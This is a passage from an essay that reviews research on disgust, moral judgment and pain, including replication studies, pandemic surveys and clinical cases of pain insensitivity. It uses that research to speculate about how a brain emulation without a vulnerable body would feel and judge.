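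In the formula above, infection does more harm to a more vulnerable person. It does no harm to an emulation, so if the brain tracked that harm accurately, rotten meat should eventually seem no worse than any other dull meal. This prediction depends on whether human disgust varies with a person's vulnerability.

In 2011, Miller and Maner reported the best-known evidence that people guard against infection more when they are more vulnerable to it. Volunteers saw a face on a screen for half a second, followed by a circle or a square, and had to name the shape as fast as possible. A slow answer suggested that the face had held their attention. Some of the faces were disfigured, which the brain may mistake for a sign of disease. The 28 people who had recently been ill took 38 milliseconds longer to answer after disfigured faces than after ordinary ones. The 66 who had not recently been ill showed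 no such delay. A recent illness can leave the body less able to resist the next, so the delay looked like a defence that grew stronger when the body needed it.

A larger study did not reproduce the effect. In *Preregistered Direct Replication of "Sick Body, Vigilant Mind"*, Tybur, Jones and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with the original photographs and software at universities in Amsterdam, Glasgow and Michigan. They published their analysis plan in advance and analysed 402 people, 151 of them recently ill. Disfigured faces slowed responses by about 16 milliseconds among the recently ill and 8 among the rest, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A further test ruled out an effect even about half as large as the original. Recent illness also did not clearly predict how disgusting people found pictures or descriptions of infection.

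The replication shares some weaknesses with the original. Split-second delays are an unreliable way to compare people's attention, and a recent cold is a crude sign of how well someone resists disease. Tybur and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that vulnerability is irrelevant.

Other studies had similar results, however. The 2018 review describes 284 adults in Bangladesh whose health records listed their diarrhoea and pneumonia for every month up to the age of five. Those who had been ill more often were no more easily disgusted as adults. A survey of 616 Australian students found no link between disgust and how often or how recently they had been ill. Some researchers expected disgust to rise with the hormone progesterone during the menstrual cycle, because one kind of immune defence dips as progesterone rises. A study of 79 women supported this, but a later one that followed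 375 women did not.

Differences in disgust between people seem to have other origins. In a study of Finnish women, levels of disgust correlated at 0.49 between identical twins and 0.23 between fraternal twins. The researchers attributed half of the variation to genes, half to experiences that twins did not share, and none to a common upbringing. Nobody has identified those experiences, but a scan would copy their effects on the brain, so an emulation of a squeamish person should also be squeamish.

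### Feeling vulnerable and disliking germs

A person's beliefs about their own vulnerability may matter more than their actual health. Howard, Davis and Serviss (2026) examined this in *A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions*, which combined results from 74 sources. They separated two attitudes that researchers often treat as one. Perceived infectability is the belief that one catches diseases easily. Germ aversion is discomfort with possible contamination, such as wanting to wash one's hands soon after shaking someone's hand.

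People who thought they caught diseases easily were only slightly more prone to disgust. Germ aversion was more strongly related to disgust, as expected, since disliking germs and being disgusted by them are nearly the same thing. An emulated man who believed he could not fall ill would score at the bottom of the scale for perceived infectability, but his germ aversion might not change. If the weak relationship between perceived infectability and disgust holds at that extreme, which nobody has tested, his disgust should fall only a little.

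Howard and colleagues also tested whether feeling vulnerable to infection makes people more easily disgusted, and therefore more hostile to outsiders. This would be expected if, as Schaller and others have proposed, fear of infection makes people wary of foreigners, who might carry unfamiliar diseases. The combined data showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. People who were more averse to germs did have more negative views of outsiders, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that some people are more prejudiced about appearance because they more often see infection where there is none.

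### What happened during the pandemic

COVID-19 let researchers see whether disgust changes with the risk of infection. Early studies suggested that disgust rose during the pandemic, but they compared different groups of people, who may have differed for other reasons. *The Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Disgust Sensitivity* (Stevenson, Saluja and Case, 2021) found that students at an Australian university scored higher during the first lockdown than earlier students had, by a moderate 0.4 standard deviations. *Disgust sensitivity in early pregnancy as a response to high pathogen risk* compared 200 women who were pregnant before the pandemic with 350 who were pregnant during it, and reported a small rise.

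Following the same people over time gives a better test. In 2019, Carr, Breese and colleagues asked 299 British adults to rate 30 unpleasant situations, such as squashing a slug with a bare foot, from 1 to 100. In March and April 2020, 151 of them rated the situations again (*The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on disgust sensitivity*, 2022). Their ratings were about two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Hygiene situations, including one that reflected how COVID-19 spreads, disgusted them no more than before.

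Schwambergová, Kaňková and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic elevates sensitivity to moral disgust but not pathogen disgust*, tested 224 Czechs during the first lockdown and again about 14 months later, when the government had lifted most restrictions. Disgust at infection and at sexual acts was much the same both times, although disgust at moral offences was higher in the lockdown. Behaviour changed far more, with average ratings of how much people avoided travel and crowds because of the virus falling from above 80 out of 100 to around 50. The study had no test from before the pandemic, so disgust could have risen early and stayed high. A Dutch study, *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, makes this less likely, at least in the Netherlands. Average disgust stayed between 4.68 and 4.77 across its surveys, compared with 4.82 in a similar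 sample ten years earlier.

Boggs, Ruisch and Fazio (2022) studied the same people over time and reached a different conclusion. In *Concern about salient pathogen threats increases sensitivity to disgust*, they argue that worry about disease raises disgust. According to Ohio State News' *Fear of catching COVID-19 heightened Americans’ disgust sensitivity*, they surveyed 500 Americans who had also taken part before the pandemic, and found heightened disgust to the extent that people felt at risk. This could be true even if average disgust hardly changed, because the worried might be a minority. Some people may also have become more anxious in general, which would make them both more worried and more easily disgusted.

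On balance, the pandemic suggests that people can change what they do about infection without much change in what disgusts them. This may be because an infected person often looks and smells healthy, so people had to rely on the news to know that a crowded room was dangerous. An emulation would also have to rely on what it had learned, rather than its senses, to know that its world was safe. But its risk of infection would disappear, whereas people's risk rose in the pandemic, and no study has followed people through the loss of all risk.

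### Disease and culture

According to one theory, groups in places with many infectious diseases become partly immune to local germs but not to those of other groups. Keeping to familiar people and customs would then protect them, so disease should make societies more conformist, more suspicious of outsiders and more politically conservative. Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013), in *Pathogens and Politics*, found that people in countries with more parasites scored higher on measures of authoritarian personality, and that these scores helped to account for authoritarian government. They found a similar pattern among small traditional societies. If disease causes these differences, a society of emulations, which cannot be infected, might become more tolerant and less conformist.

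The main objection is that countries are not independent. Norway and Sweden have similar climates, histories and institutions, so if both have little disease and liberal politics, they are not two separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians call this Galton's problem. *Parasites and politics* argues that shared ancestry, geographic proximity and the tendency of many national traits to vary together distort such comparisons.

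Horita and Takezawa (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress*, showed how much the objection matters. Disease predicted all four of their measures of conformity when they treated countries as independent, two when they allowed average conformity to differ between regions of the world, and only one when they also allowed the effect of disease to differ by region. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* has since reported that epidemics do not predict collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual.

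Disgust does not appear to explain the link between disease and traditionalism. The 2018 review describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in 30 countries, in which people in countries with more disease were more traditional but no more easily disgusted. The review suggests a reason. Suppose a very squeamish person touches 1% of the pathogens they come across, and a less squeamish person touches 5%. After n encounters, the chance of at least one contact is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, where c is 0.01 for the very squeamish person and 0.05 for the less squeamish one.

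| Encounters with pathogens in a week | Risk for the very squeamish person | Risk for the less squeamish person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 7% | 30% |
| 350 | 97% | almost 100% |

Squeamishness helps a great deal where pathogens are fairly rare and very little where they are everywhere, so we have no reason to expect disgust to rise steadily with disease. The top row, which is not part of the original example, describes an emulation, for whom disgust prevents no infections but still means missing meals and company.

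### Rotten food, strangers and sex in an emulation

Suppose an emulated man finds a rotten chicken in his virtual fridge, shakes a stranger's sweaty hand and receives a sexual advance from a cousin who grew up in his home. Everything below about him is inferred from evidence about people who could all fall ill.

With a **faithful body**, his disgust should change little. There is evidence that smell and touch set off disgust and that nausea creates lasting aversions. If the virtual body supplies all these signals, the chicken, the hand and the cousin's advance would probably repel him about as much as before. Virtual food poisoning would give him new dislikes.

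In a **harmless body**, he cannot get ill from the chicken but may still smell it. In Bangladesh and Australia, people who had often been ill were no more easily disgusted than those who had not. This suggests that disgust can persist without regular infections, so the chicken should keep disgusting him for years. He could perhaps get used to it by repeatedly eating it without feeling sick, but his disgust would discourage him from trying. If his designers had also removed hunger, he would lack something that normally makes people less fussy.

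The same man might shake more hands. People avoided crowds during the pandemic because of what they knew, and he would know that crowds were safe. He might accept more casual sex for the same reason, even if his disgust had not changed. The meta-analysis gives no reason to expect that feeling safe from disease would make him like foreigners more. The evidence is that growing up together is a cue of kinship. A scan would copy his memories of growing up with his cousin, so even though no child could result, his aversion to sex with his cousin should remain.

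With **missing body signals**, he might recognise the rotten chicken by sight but smell nothing and feel no nausea. People commonly feel sick when disgusted, and some report nausea at just the thought of incest between siblings. His disgust at both the chicken and his cousin would therefore probably be weaker, though this doesn't prove that disgust needs nausea. He also couldn't acquire a new aversion the way Seligman did. The stranger's hand would not feel damp. His reaction to sex is harder to predict, because he might lack the bodily sensations of arousal as well as disgust, and arousal normally makes other people's bodies less disgusting.

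In an **edited brain**, the result would depend on which step the engineer changed. Parents can recognise filth and yet mind it less, so reducing the weight his brain gave to infection might leave him able to tell that the chicken was rotten without recoiling from it or from the stranger's hand. Changing the cues for kinship might affect only his response to his cousin. But if sexual disgust uses the nausea and withdrawal that first evolved as a defence against pathogens, as the 2013 model proposes, an engineer who removed those responses to make him less fussy about food could also weaken his aversion to incest.

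## How much of moral judgment rests on disgust?

People call both mouldy food and corrupt politicians disgusting. If this is more than a figure of speech, an emulated man who lost his disgust might change his moral judgments as well as his reaction to rotten food. For instance, he might see nothing wrong with eating a dead pet, or object less to theft.

### What disgust would have to do

Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, distinguish three claims about disgust and morality, following a review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin. The elicitation claim is that wrongdoing causes disgust, so that people can feel disgusted when they read about a betrayal. The amplification claim is that disgust makes people condemn a wrong more harshly. The stronger moralisation claim is that disgust can make an act seem wrong to people who would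 otherwise have no moral objection to it.

Moral violations could elicit disgust without disgust influencing judgment. A man who lost his disgust would then feel differently about a bribe but think it just as wrong. If disgust amplifies judgments, he would condemn the same acts as before, but some less severely. If it moralises acts, he would no longer think some of them were wrong. So a mind without disgust would judge differently only if amplification or moralisation were true. Matsuo and colleagues note that there is little research on moralisation.

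Most experiments on amplification use incidental disgust, meaning disgust at something unrelated to the act being judged, such as a bad smell in the room. They test whether people mistake their reaction to the smell for a reaction to the act. An emulation without disgust would also lack disgust at the act itself, which these experiments don't test. Disgust at incest might affect how people judge it even if a bad smell does not.

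### Wrongdoing does cause disgust

Elicitation has good support. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, combined 78 studies with 10,617 participants and found that moral violations increased disgust by 0.55. This number is a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation

Sexual offences had the largest effect on disgust, at 0.80 standard deviations, followed by religious offences at 0.67 and social issues at 0.43. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

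The disgust people report at a swindle seems to be partly physical. Salvo and colleagues found similar effects whether researchers asked people how they felt, recorded their facial muscles or watched whether they washed afterwards, which suggests that people aren't just calling their anger disgust. The philosopher Joshua May nevertheless concludes in *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (2018) that disgust is typically an effect of moral judgment rather than a cause, and that at best it sometimes slightly strengthens a belief the person already holds.

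### The bitter drink

The best-known evidence for amplification came from a small experiment that Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz published in 2011. They gave each of 57 people water, a sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, an unpleasant-tasting herbal digestive aid. The participants then read six short stories and rated how wrong each character's behaviour was, from 0 to 100. In one, a man has a sexual relationship with his second cousin, and in another, a man cooks and eats his dead dog. The others describe a politician who takes bribes, a shoplifter, a lawyer looking for clients in a hospital emergency room and a student who takes library books without checking them out.

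People who had drunk the bitters judged much more harshly than those who had drunk water (an effect size of 1.09) or punch (1.22). But only 15 people in the final analysis had drunk the bitters, and small experiments can easily exaggerate an effect.

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies in the United States and Europe. The average wrongness rating was 70.65 after bitters, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the sweet drink. If disgust made people harsher, the ratings should have been highest after the bitters, but they were highest after the sweet drink. The original study had found its largest effect among political conservatives, but the 142 conservatives in the replication also judged more harshly after the sweet drink than after the bitters.

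The bitters did disgust people, who rated the drink 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.36 for water. This failure to find an effect is therefore more informative than some others. Matsuo and colleagues, for example, asked 249 Japanese adults to spend six minutes writing about something that had made them feel sick, while another 249 wrote about an ordinary day at home. The two groups judged wrongdoing equally harshly, but the first group reported no more disgust than the second, so the experiment could not show whether disgust affects moral judgment.

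The replication does not rule out a narrower effect. Only the stories about the cousin and the dog concern what psychologists call purity, the idea that some uses of the body are degrading or unclean even when they hurt nobody. If disgust affects only judgments about purity, averaging the judgments of all six stories would hide much of the effect.

### Why two reviews disagree

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments and found that disgust amplified moral judgment by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. In the largest of the bitter-drink replications, where ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points, that would be about a point and a half out of 100. Even this may be too high, because journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect and reject those that don't. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this publication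 bias, the effect fell to effectively zero (−0.01).

Ten years later, Salvo and colleagues reported an amplification effect of 0.40. The two reviews differ in what they counted.

| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of amplification | 50 | 101 |
| Unpublished studies | Included | Left out |
| Kind of disgust | Induced by an experimenter | Induced, or a lasting tendency to feel disgust |
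| What it might affect | Moral judgments | Moral judgments, behaviour and emotions, as well as political, religious and other attitudes |
| Average effect | 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | 0.40 |

Much of the gap comes from studies that induced no disgust. In 40 of the studies that Salvo and colleagues included, researchers measured how easily disgusted people were in general and compared this with their moral views. These studies averaged 0.54. The 61 studies of temporary disgust averaged 0.30, which is closer to Landy and Goodwin's estimate but still well above it.

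The absence of unpublished work may explain part of the remaining difference. Salvo and colleagues acknowledge that leaving it out could bias their result, although their own tests found little sign of publication bias. The studies they list also include the original bitter-drink experiment but not its much larger replication. Results varied so widely between studies that any single average is a poor guide. Tastes, smells and other sensory methods had an average effect of 0.41, dirty surroundings 0.05 and cleansing tasks 0.00. The last figure fits an earlier failure to repeat a well-known finding that people judge less harshly when they feel clean, in a replication by Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*

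Landy and Goodwin's review is the better guide to the effect of temporary, unrelated disgust, because it includes unpublished experiments and the later replication supports it. The larger figure from Salvo and colleagues is relevant to a lasting tendency to feel disgust, which is closer to what an emulation might lose, but it comes mostly from correlational studies. People who are easily disgusted also tend to judge incompetence and ugliness harshly, and people prone to other unpleasant emotions judge wrongdoing more harshly. Easily disgusted people may therefore be harsher or more emotional in general, in which case removing their disgust would not make them lenient.

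Landy (2025) reviews both kinds of study in *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, along with research on whether wrongdoing evokes disgust and whether disgust responds to moral content. He presents the dispute as a thesis and an antithesis and offers several ways to reconcile them. One possibility that fits the evidence here is that a passing bad taste hardly affects moral judgment, while disgust at the act itself affects a limited set of judgments.

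Salvo and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of morality supports the same conclusion. Disgust had an average effect of 0.43 on judgments about breaking rules or duties, including rules whose violation harms nobody. For judgments about failing to help or protect others, the effect was −0.20, which was not statistically different from zero. The second figure comes from only five studies with 411 participants, so it is weak evidence that disgust has no effect on such judgments.

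Culture may also affect the link. The average amplification effect was 0.43 in Western countries but only 0.06 in China, Singapore and Taiwan. If people learn from their culture to connect disgust with morality, two emulations that lost the same amount of disgust might change their judgments by different amounts, depending on where the original people grew up.

### Is it disgust or just discomfort?

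A bad smell is unpleasant as well as disgusting, and any unpleasant feeling might make people judge more harshly. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016) tested this by asking people to judge offences while they held one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The people with a hand in ice water judged most harshly, especially when the offence was moderate.

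In a second experiment, people touching the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, while people with a hand in ice water did the opposite. Disgust may therefore affect which acts people condemn most, and discomfort can make them harsher more generally.

An emulated man whose body never felt cold, tired or sore might therefore be slightly more lenient even if his disgust were intact. If he had also lost his disgust, an observer who noticed only that he had become more forgiving could easily mistake the effect of comfort for an effect of that loss.

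### What happens when people feel less disgust?

Experiments that reduce disgust are closer to an emulation's situation than experiments that add it. *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments* (Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel, 2019) used ginger, which can relieve nausea. If people condemn some acts partly because the acts make them feel sick, settling their stomachs should make them more lenient.

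In *Moral offense or stomachache*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Tracy describes how the team filled hundreds of capsules with powdered ginger or sugar. Neither the participants nor the assistants running the experiment knew who had received which. After 40 minutes, the participants read about possible offences and rated how wrong they were. People who had taken ginger were more lenient about someone urinating in a public pool, someone eating fully sanitised faeces, or a man buying an inflatable sex doll that looked like his receptionist.

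Ginger affected only some judgments. It did not change judgments of acts that a separate group had rated as severe, such as a family eating their dead dog. It also did not change opinions about harm or fairness, such as whether it is wrong to drive drunk or leave a waiter without a tip. Tracy suggests that people rely on their gut feelings when an act disgusts them but they have no firm opinion about whether it is wrong, and that settling their stomach does not change an opinion they already hold firmly.

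This is the best evidence that losing disgust would change moral judgments, but it may not be reliable. Alladin, Judson and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust*, criticise the first experiment in the series, which tested whether ginger reduced disgust at pictures of things such as bodily fluids. Among its 242 participants, the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). A significant result for moderately disgusting pictures (p = 0.04) was one of 11 tests. If ginger did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual cut-off of 0.05 would be

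1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

This criticism weakens the explanation for the experiments on moral judgment, though it is not directly about them. If ginger hardly reduces disgust, it is unclear how ginger could change moral judgments by reducing it.

Alladin and colleagues describe a smaller trial with a stronger drug and a clearer result. Twenty-five people took domperidone, which steadies the stomach's rhythm and barely enters the brain, and took a placebo on another occasion. The researchers rewarded them for looking directly at disgusting pictures. On domperidone, people looked away less from pictures of bodily waste, but they did not report feeling less disgusted. An emulation without signals from a stomach might likewise avoid filth less while still calling it disgusting. The trial did not test moral judgments.

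Salvo and colleagues cite two studies, which some of them worked on, in which a weak electric current through the scalp indirectly raised or lowered activity in the insula, a region involved in disgust and in sensing the body. Lowering it reduced disgust and made people less severe about breaches of moral rules, but not about failures of altruism. This resembles a mild, temporary version of an edited brain. But the current also affects other parts of the brain, so it could have changed judgments in some other way.

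Brain damage can reduce disgust for much longer. A stroke that damaged the insula and nearby regions left a man known as N.K. less disgusted than most people by revolting things. His case shows that a person can lose much of their disgust and keep other emotions. But researchers studied how he recognised and felt disgust, and his case does not show whether his moral views changed.

### Worry about COVID-19

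Henderson and Schnall (2021), in *Disease and Disapproval*, examined whether people who feared a real disease made harsher moral judgments. They surveyed 913 Americans in three studies between March and May 2020, asking how worried they were about catching COVID-19 and how wrong they considered 60 offences, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, the more worried participants gave an average rating of 3.42, compared with 3.18 among the less worried. The gap was almost identical in the second study and about half as large in the third.

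Across the three studies the correlation was 0.15, so worry accounted for about 2% of the variation in how severely people judged. The correlation was strongest for purity, at 0.16, and ranged from 0.11 to 0.13 for harm, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Differences in political views did not explain the correlation.

This link does not show that worry about infection made people harsher. In their first study, Henderson and Schnall tried to increase worry by giving half the participants a newspaper article about the dangers of the virus, but those people were no more worried than the people who read about national parks. They also point out that conscientious people may take more care to avoid disease and object more strongly to wrongdoing. Generally anxious people might also worry more about the virus and see every offence as more threatening. Either trait would explain why people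 who worried more also judged unfairness more harshly, even though unfairness carries no risk of infection.

In the third study, the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for how easily contamination disgusted people. Henderson and Schnall conclude that concern about contamination largely explains the link. They may be right, but a lasting tendency to feel disgust could also have caused both the worry and the severity. The correlation therefore gives little reason to expect an emulation to become more forgiving once it knows it cannot catch anything. Even if worry caused the whole difference, removing the worry would lower the man's ratings by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

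### Kass and Nussbaum

Even if disgust does influence moral judgment, we might be better off without that influence. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended disgust in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He argued that nobody can fully explain what is wrong with incest between a father and his adult daughter, mutilating a corpse or eating human flesh, but that this gives us no reason to doubt that these acts are wrong. He thought repugnance can reveal that something valuable has been violated before we can explain what it is. He acknowledged that repugnance is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them.

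Psychologists have found that people often condemn harmless incest while struggling to say why. Kass could take this as a sign that they see something they can't put into words. But people might also react this way if they had inherited a feeling that once protected them from infection or inbreeding, and still had it where neither was a risk. To tell these explanations apart, we would need some other way to know which acts are wrong, and we could then rely on that instead of disgust. The strength of people's disgust also doesn't match how serious a wrong is. Cheating a widow out of her savings may be worse than eating a dead dog, but eating the dog is more likely to disgust people.

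The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a poor basis for law because it expresses discomfort with having an animal body that leaks, smells and decays. People project this discomfort onto others, and at various times have described Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes as slimy or contaminating. Nussbaum prefers indignation as a guide because it responds to harm or injustice and other people can examine the reasons for it.

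Her explanation has the same weakness as Rozin, Haidt and McCauley's theory, since much of what animals do disgusts nobody. But her historical argument does not depend on that explanation. People have repeatedly felt disgust at groups who had done nothing wrong, which makes disgust unreliable whether it evolved to hide our animal nature or to protect us from microbes.

Kass and Nussbaum would disagree about what an emulation loses with its disgust. On Kass's view, the emulated man might take part in serious wrongs without feeling that anything was amiss, much as someone who has lost their sense of smell can't notice a gas leak. The loss might matter especially when he decided whether to copy himself, since Kass's main concern was duplicating human beings. But much of what Kass wanted to protect concerns birth, sex and the dignity of the body, some of which may have no clear equivalent in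 a mind without a biological body.

On Nussbaum's view, the man would lose a source of prejudice and keep indignation, which is a better moral guide. Because his body would never decay, he would also have less discomfort to project onto others. But if he still felt some disgust, he might direct it at people who still had biological bodies, because they would sweat, fall ill and die while he did not.

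Kass and Nussbaum both assume that disgust strongly influences what people think is wrong. If May is right that disgust usually follows a judgment already made, the man would lose less wisdom without it than Kass feared, but he would also keep more of his prejudices than Nussbaum might hope.

### Which judgments would soften?

An emulated man whose body cannot be hurt would probably keep most of his disgust for years, so loss of disgust should change his moral judgments little. Some judgments might still soften because the facts had changed, even if he felt as disgusted as ever. For example, he could become more relaxed about urinating in a virtual pool, which contaminates nobody, or about eating a roast dog made of software, which need never have been a pet.

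If missing body signals or an edited brain reduced his disgust, his judgments about purity would be the most likely to soften, especially those he held weakly. The ginger experiments suggest that he might become more tolerant of unusual foods and of private sexual behaviour that harms nobody. He would probably still condemn eating a family pet or having sex with a sibling, because the scan would have copied his firm beliefs about these acts and what he had learned about why people object to them. But ginger's effects last a few hours, and nobody knows whether such beliefs would survive decades without the feeling that may have helped to form them.

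It is harder to predict how an emulation would judge the treatment of corpses. Some people may think it wrong to handle a dead body casually because touching one disgusts them, and that objection could weaken without the disgust. But people also object because the dead person had wishes and the relatives may be hurt, and neither reason depends on disgust. The emulated man might have a corpse of his own, since scanning destroys the original brain. He could be less squeamish than his family about what happened to it and still agree to a funeral for their sake.

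His views on violence, theft and cheating should change least. Ginger did not alter judgments about harm or fairness, and four of the six stories in the bitter-drink replication concerned dishonest or exploitative behaviour. People can recognise a victim or a broken agreement without feeling sick. The main reason for doubt is that the correlation with worry about COVID-19 extended to harm and fairness, but general anxiety could explain that.

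Losing disgust might matter most for questions that no human has had to settle, such as whether the man could merge his memories with his sister's or rent out a copy of his body for sex. If Tracy is right that gut feelings have the most influence where people have no firm opinion, a scan would provide little to replace them on these questions. A person who still felt disgust might refuse at once, but the man would have to work out whether anyone would be harmed.

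## What does pain do, and what is lost without it?

Disgust keeps people away from things that might harm them later. Pain responds to harm that is happening now or has just happened, and is much harder to ignore. An emulation whose body cannot be harmed would not need pain for protection. But people also learn from pain, and may use their own pain to understand other people's, so losing it could matter even to someone who never needs protection.

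### From the skin to the brain

Nociceptors are nerve cells whose endings respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. The Conversation's *Why don't some people feel pain?* compares a nerve cell to a battery because its inside is more negative than its outside. When something harmful reaches the ending, channels in the cell's membrane open, sodium flows in and an electrical pulse runs along the fibre. After a burn, fast fibres produce the first, sharp pain, and slower ones produce the ache that follows.

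The fibres end in the spinal cord. Some neurons there activate the muscles that pull the hand away, while others carry the signal up to the brain. The brain also sends signals down that can weaken the incoming signal before it leaves the spinal cord, partly by releasing the body's own opioids. This helps explain why injured soldiers sometimes feel no pain until later.

In the brain, the pain signal takes roughly two routes. One leads to the somatosensory cortex, where activity reflects the pain's location and strength. The other leads to the insula and cingulate cortex, which have more to do with how unpleasant the pain is. Nagasako (2003) calls these the sensory-discriminative and affective-motivational components of pain. A third, cognitive-evaluative component covers what the person takes the pain to mean.

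A pain's strength and unpleasantness usually rise and fall together, but they can change separately. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised volunteers who were holding a hand in painfully hot water, and suggested that the pain was becoming more or less unpleasant. Their ratings of unpleasantness changed much more than their ratings of strength, and activity in the cingulate cortex changed along with the unpleasantness.

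### Withdrawing, resting and learning

Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away in a fraction of a second and may not feel pain until afterward. That pain protects the injury while it heals. Damaged cells release chemicals that make nearby nociceptors fire more easily, and neurons in the spinal cord amplify the signals, so even a shirt hurts on sunburnt shoulders. This sensitivity also makes someone with a sprained ankle limp, giving the ligaments time to mend.

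People also learn from pain to avoid what hurt them. A child who burns a finger on a glowing stove ring learns to link the ring with the burn, often after a single accident, and keeps away from it for years.

A designer could give an emulation some of these effects without the others. If virtual skin stung for a moment and then felt normal, the emulated woman at the stove would still snatch her hand away and probably learn to avoid the ring. She would not nurse the hand afterwards, but a virtual hand needs no time to heal.

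### People who have never felt pain

A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain and have never felt pain from an injury. *Nature*'s *Abstractions* (2006) describes how the geneticist Geoffrey Woods found six such people in northern Pakistan and traced their condition to the gene SCN9A. His team had first heard of a boy there, a street performer who pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. The boy died at about 14, before they could examine him, after jumping off a roof while playing with friends.

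Mutations in several other genes have the same result. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* and *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explain how the main ones work.

| Gene | What goes wrong | Other common signs |
|---|---|---|
| SCN9A | Nociceptors lack a working sodium channel, Nav1.7, and cannot start a pain signal | No sense of smell |
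| NTRK1 | Nociceptors do not respond to a growth factor they need to survive | No sweating, so the body overheats |
| PRDM12 | Nociceptors do not develop properly | Few tears and a weak blink reflex |
| SCN11A | A different sodium channel, Nav1.9, is overactive and disrupts signalling | Gut problems and weak muscles |

People born unable to feel pain start injuring themselves when their first teeth come in. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy with NTRK1 mutations who had severe sores from teething at four months and lost those teeth two months later. He barely complained when he bit off part of his tongue, and an X-ray revealed a skull fracture that nobody had noticed. Older children break bones and burn themselves. Many scratch their corneas without knowing it, and *Ocular manifestations among patients with congenital insensitivity to pain due to variants* lists corneal ulcers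 and clouding among the consequences. By adulthood, repeated unnoticed injuries can destroy a joint.

Children with SCN9A mutations typically have normal intelligence and can understand a warning, but warnings protect a small child less well than pain does. Pain would stop most children from breaking their own fingers after the first one, but in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul remembers breaking his fingers in protest when he was refused crisps before dinner.

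An emulation whose body cannot be damaged could not suffer these injuries. But if it controlled a robot without damage signals, the robot's joints might wear out much as these patients' joints do, though its owner could replace them. The emulated person would probably be more careful than Paul was as a child, because they grew up with pain and learned from it what causes injury.

BSCB's *Understanding the bliss of pain* explains that other mutations in SCN9A greatly increase pain. Some people with an overactive Nav1.7 channel have attacks of burning pain in their hands and feet when they are warm. An emulation's skin would need virtual nerves, and setting this channel wrongly in them could leave the emulation numb to pain or in agony. Switching the channel off everywhere could also remove the sense of smell, and with it much of the disgust at rotten food.

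### Pain that does not bother anyone

Pain asymbolia is a rare result of brain damage. Patients say that a pinprick hurts and can point to where, but they smile or laugh, and may hold out a hand for more. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the condition in the 1920s. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six cases and concluded that damage to the insula was probably critical, because it cuts the connection between sensory areas and areas involved in emotion.

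The philosopher Nikola Grahek, in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, concluded that these patients feel pain without being in pain. In his view, ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasant feeling and an urge to act. Asymbolia leaves only the sensation, which doesn't make anyone act on its own. If he is right, pain hurts because the brain adds something to the sensation, and an engineer might be able to remove what it adds.

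Colin Klein explains asymbolia differently in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). He thinks a pain is like an order to protect part of the body. Asymbolic patients still receive the order, and their pain may be quite normal, but the order does not move them because they no longer care about their bodies as other people do. On this view, they have lost something more general than the unpleasantness of pain.

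The two readings differ over threats that cause no pain. If only pain had lost its unpleasantness, a patient should still duck when someone swung a fist. Berthier's patients failed to react to pinpricks and also to threatening gestures and spoken threats, which favours Klein's reading. This isn't conclusive, because damage to the insula could impair responses to pain and to threats separately. There are also very few patients, and a person with brain damage may struggle to describe an unfamiliar experience.

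If an engineer removed only the unpleasantness of a burn, an emulated woman at a stove could still notice the heat, decide that it was bad for her hand and move it. If the edit also stopped her caring about her body, she might leave her hand there, and might not step out of the way of a lorry while using a robot. Testing her with painful stimuli alone would not reveal which edit the engineer had made, so someone would also have to threaten her with something painless.

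### Jo Cameron's painless hand operation

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, was 66 when doctors discovered how little pain she felt. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. She had a bone removed from the base of her thumb, an operation that is usually very painful afterwards, but she took nothing stronger than paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10, even after the nerve block had worn off. She had previously had a hip replaced because of severe arthritis, which had not hurt. She often noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled her flesh, and very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow".

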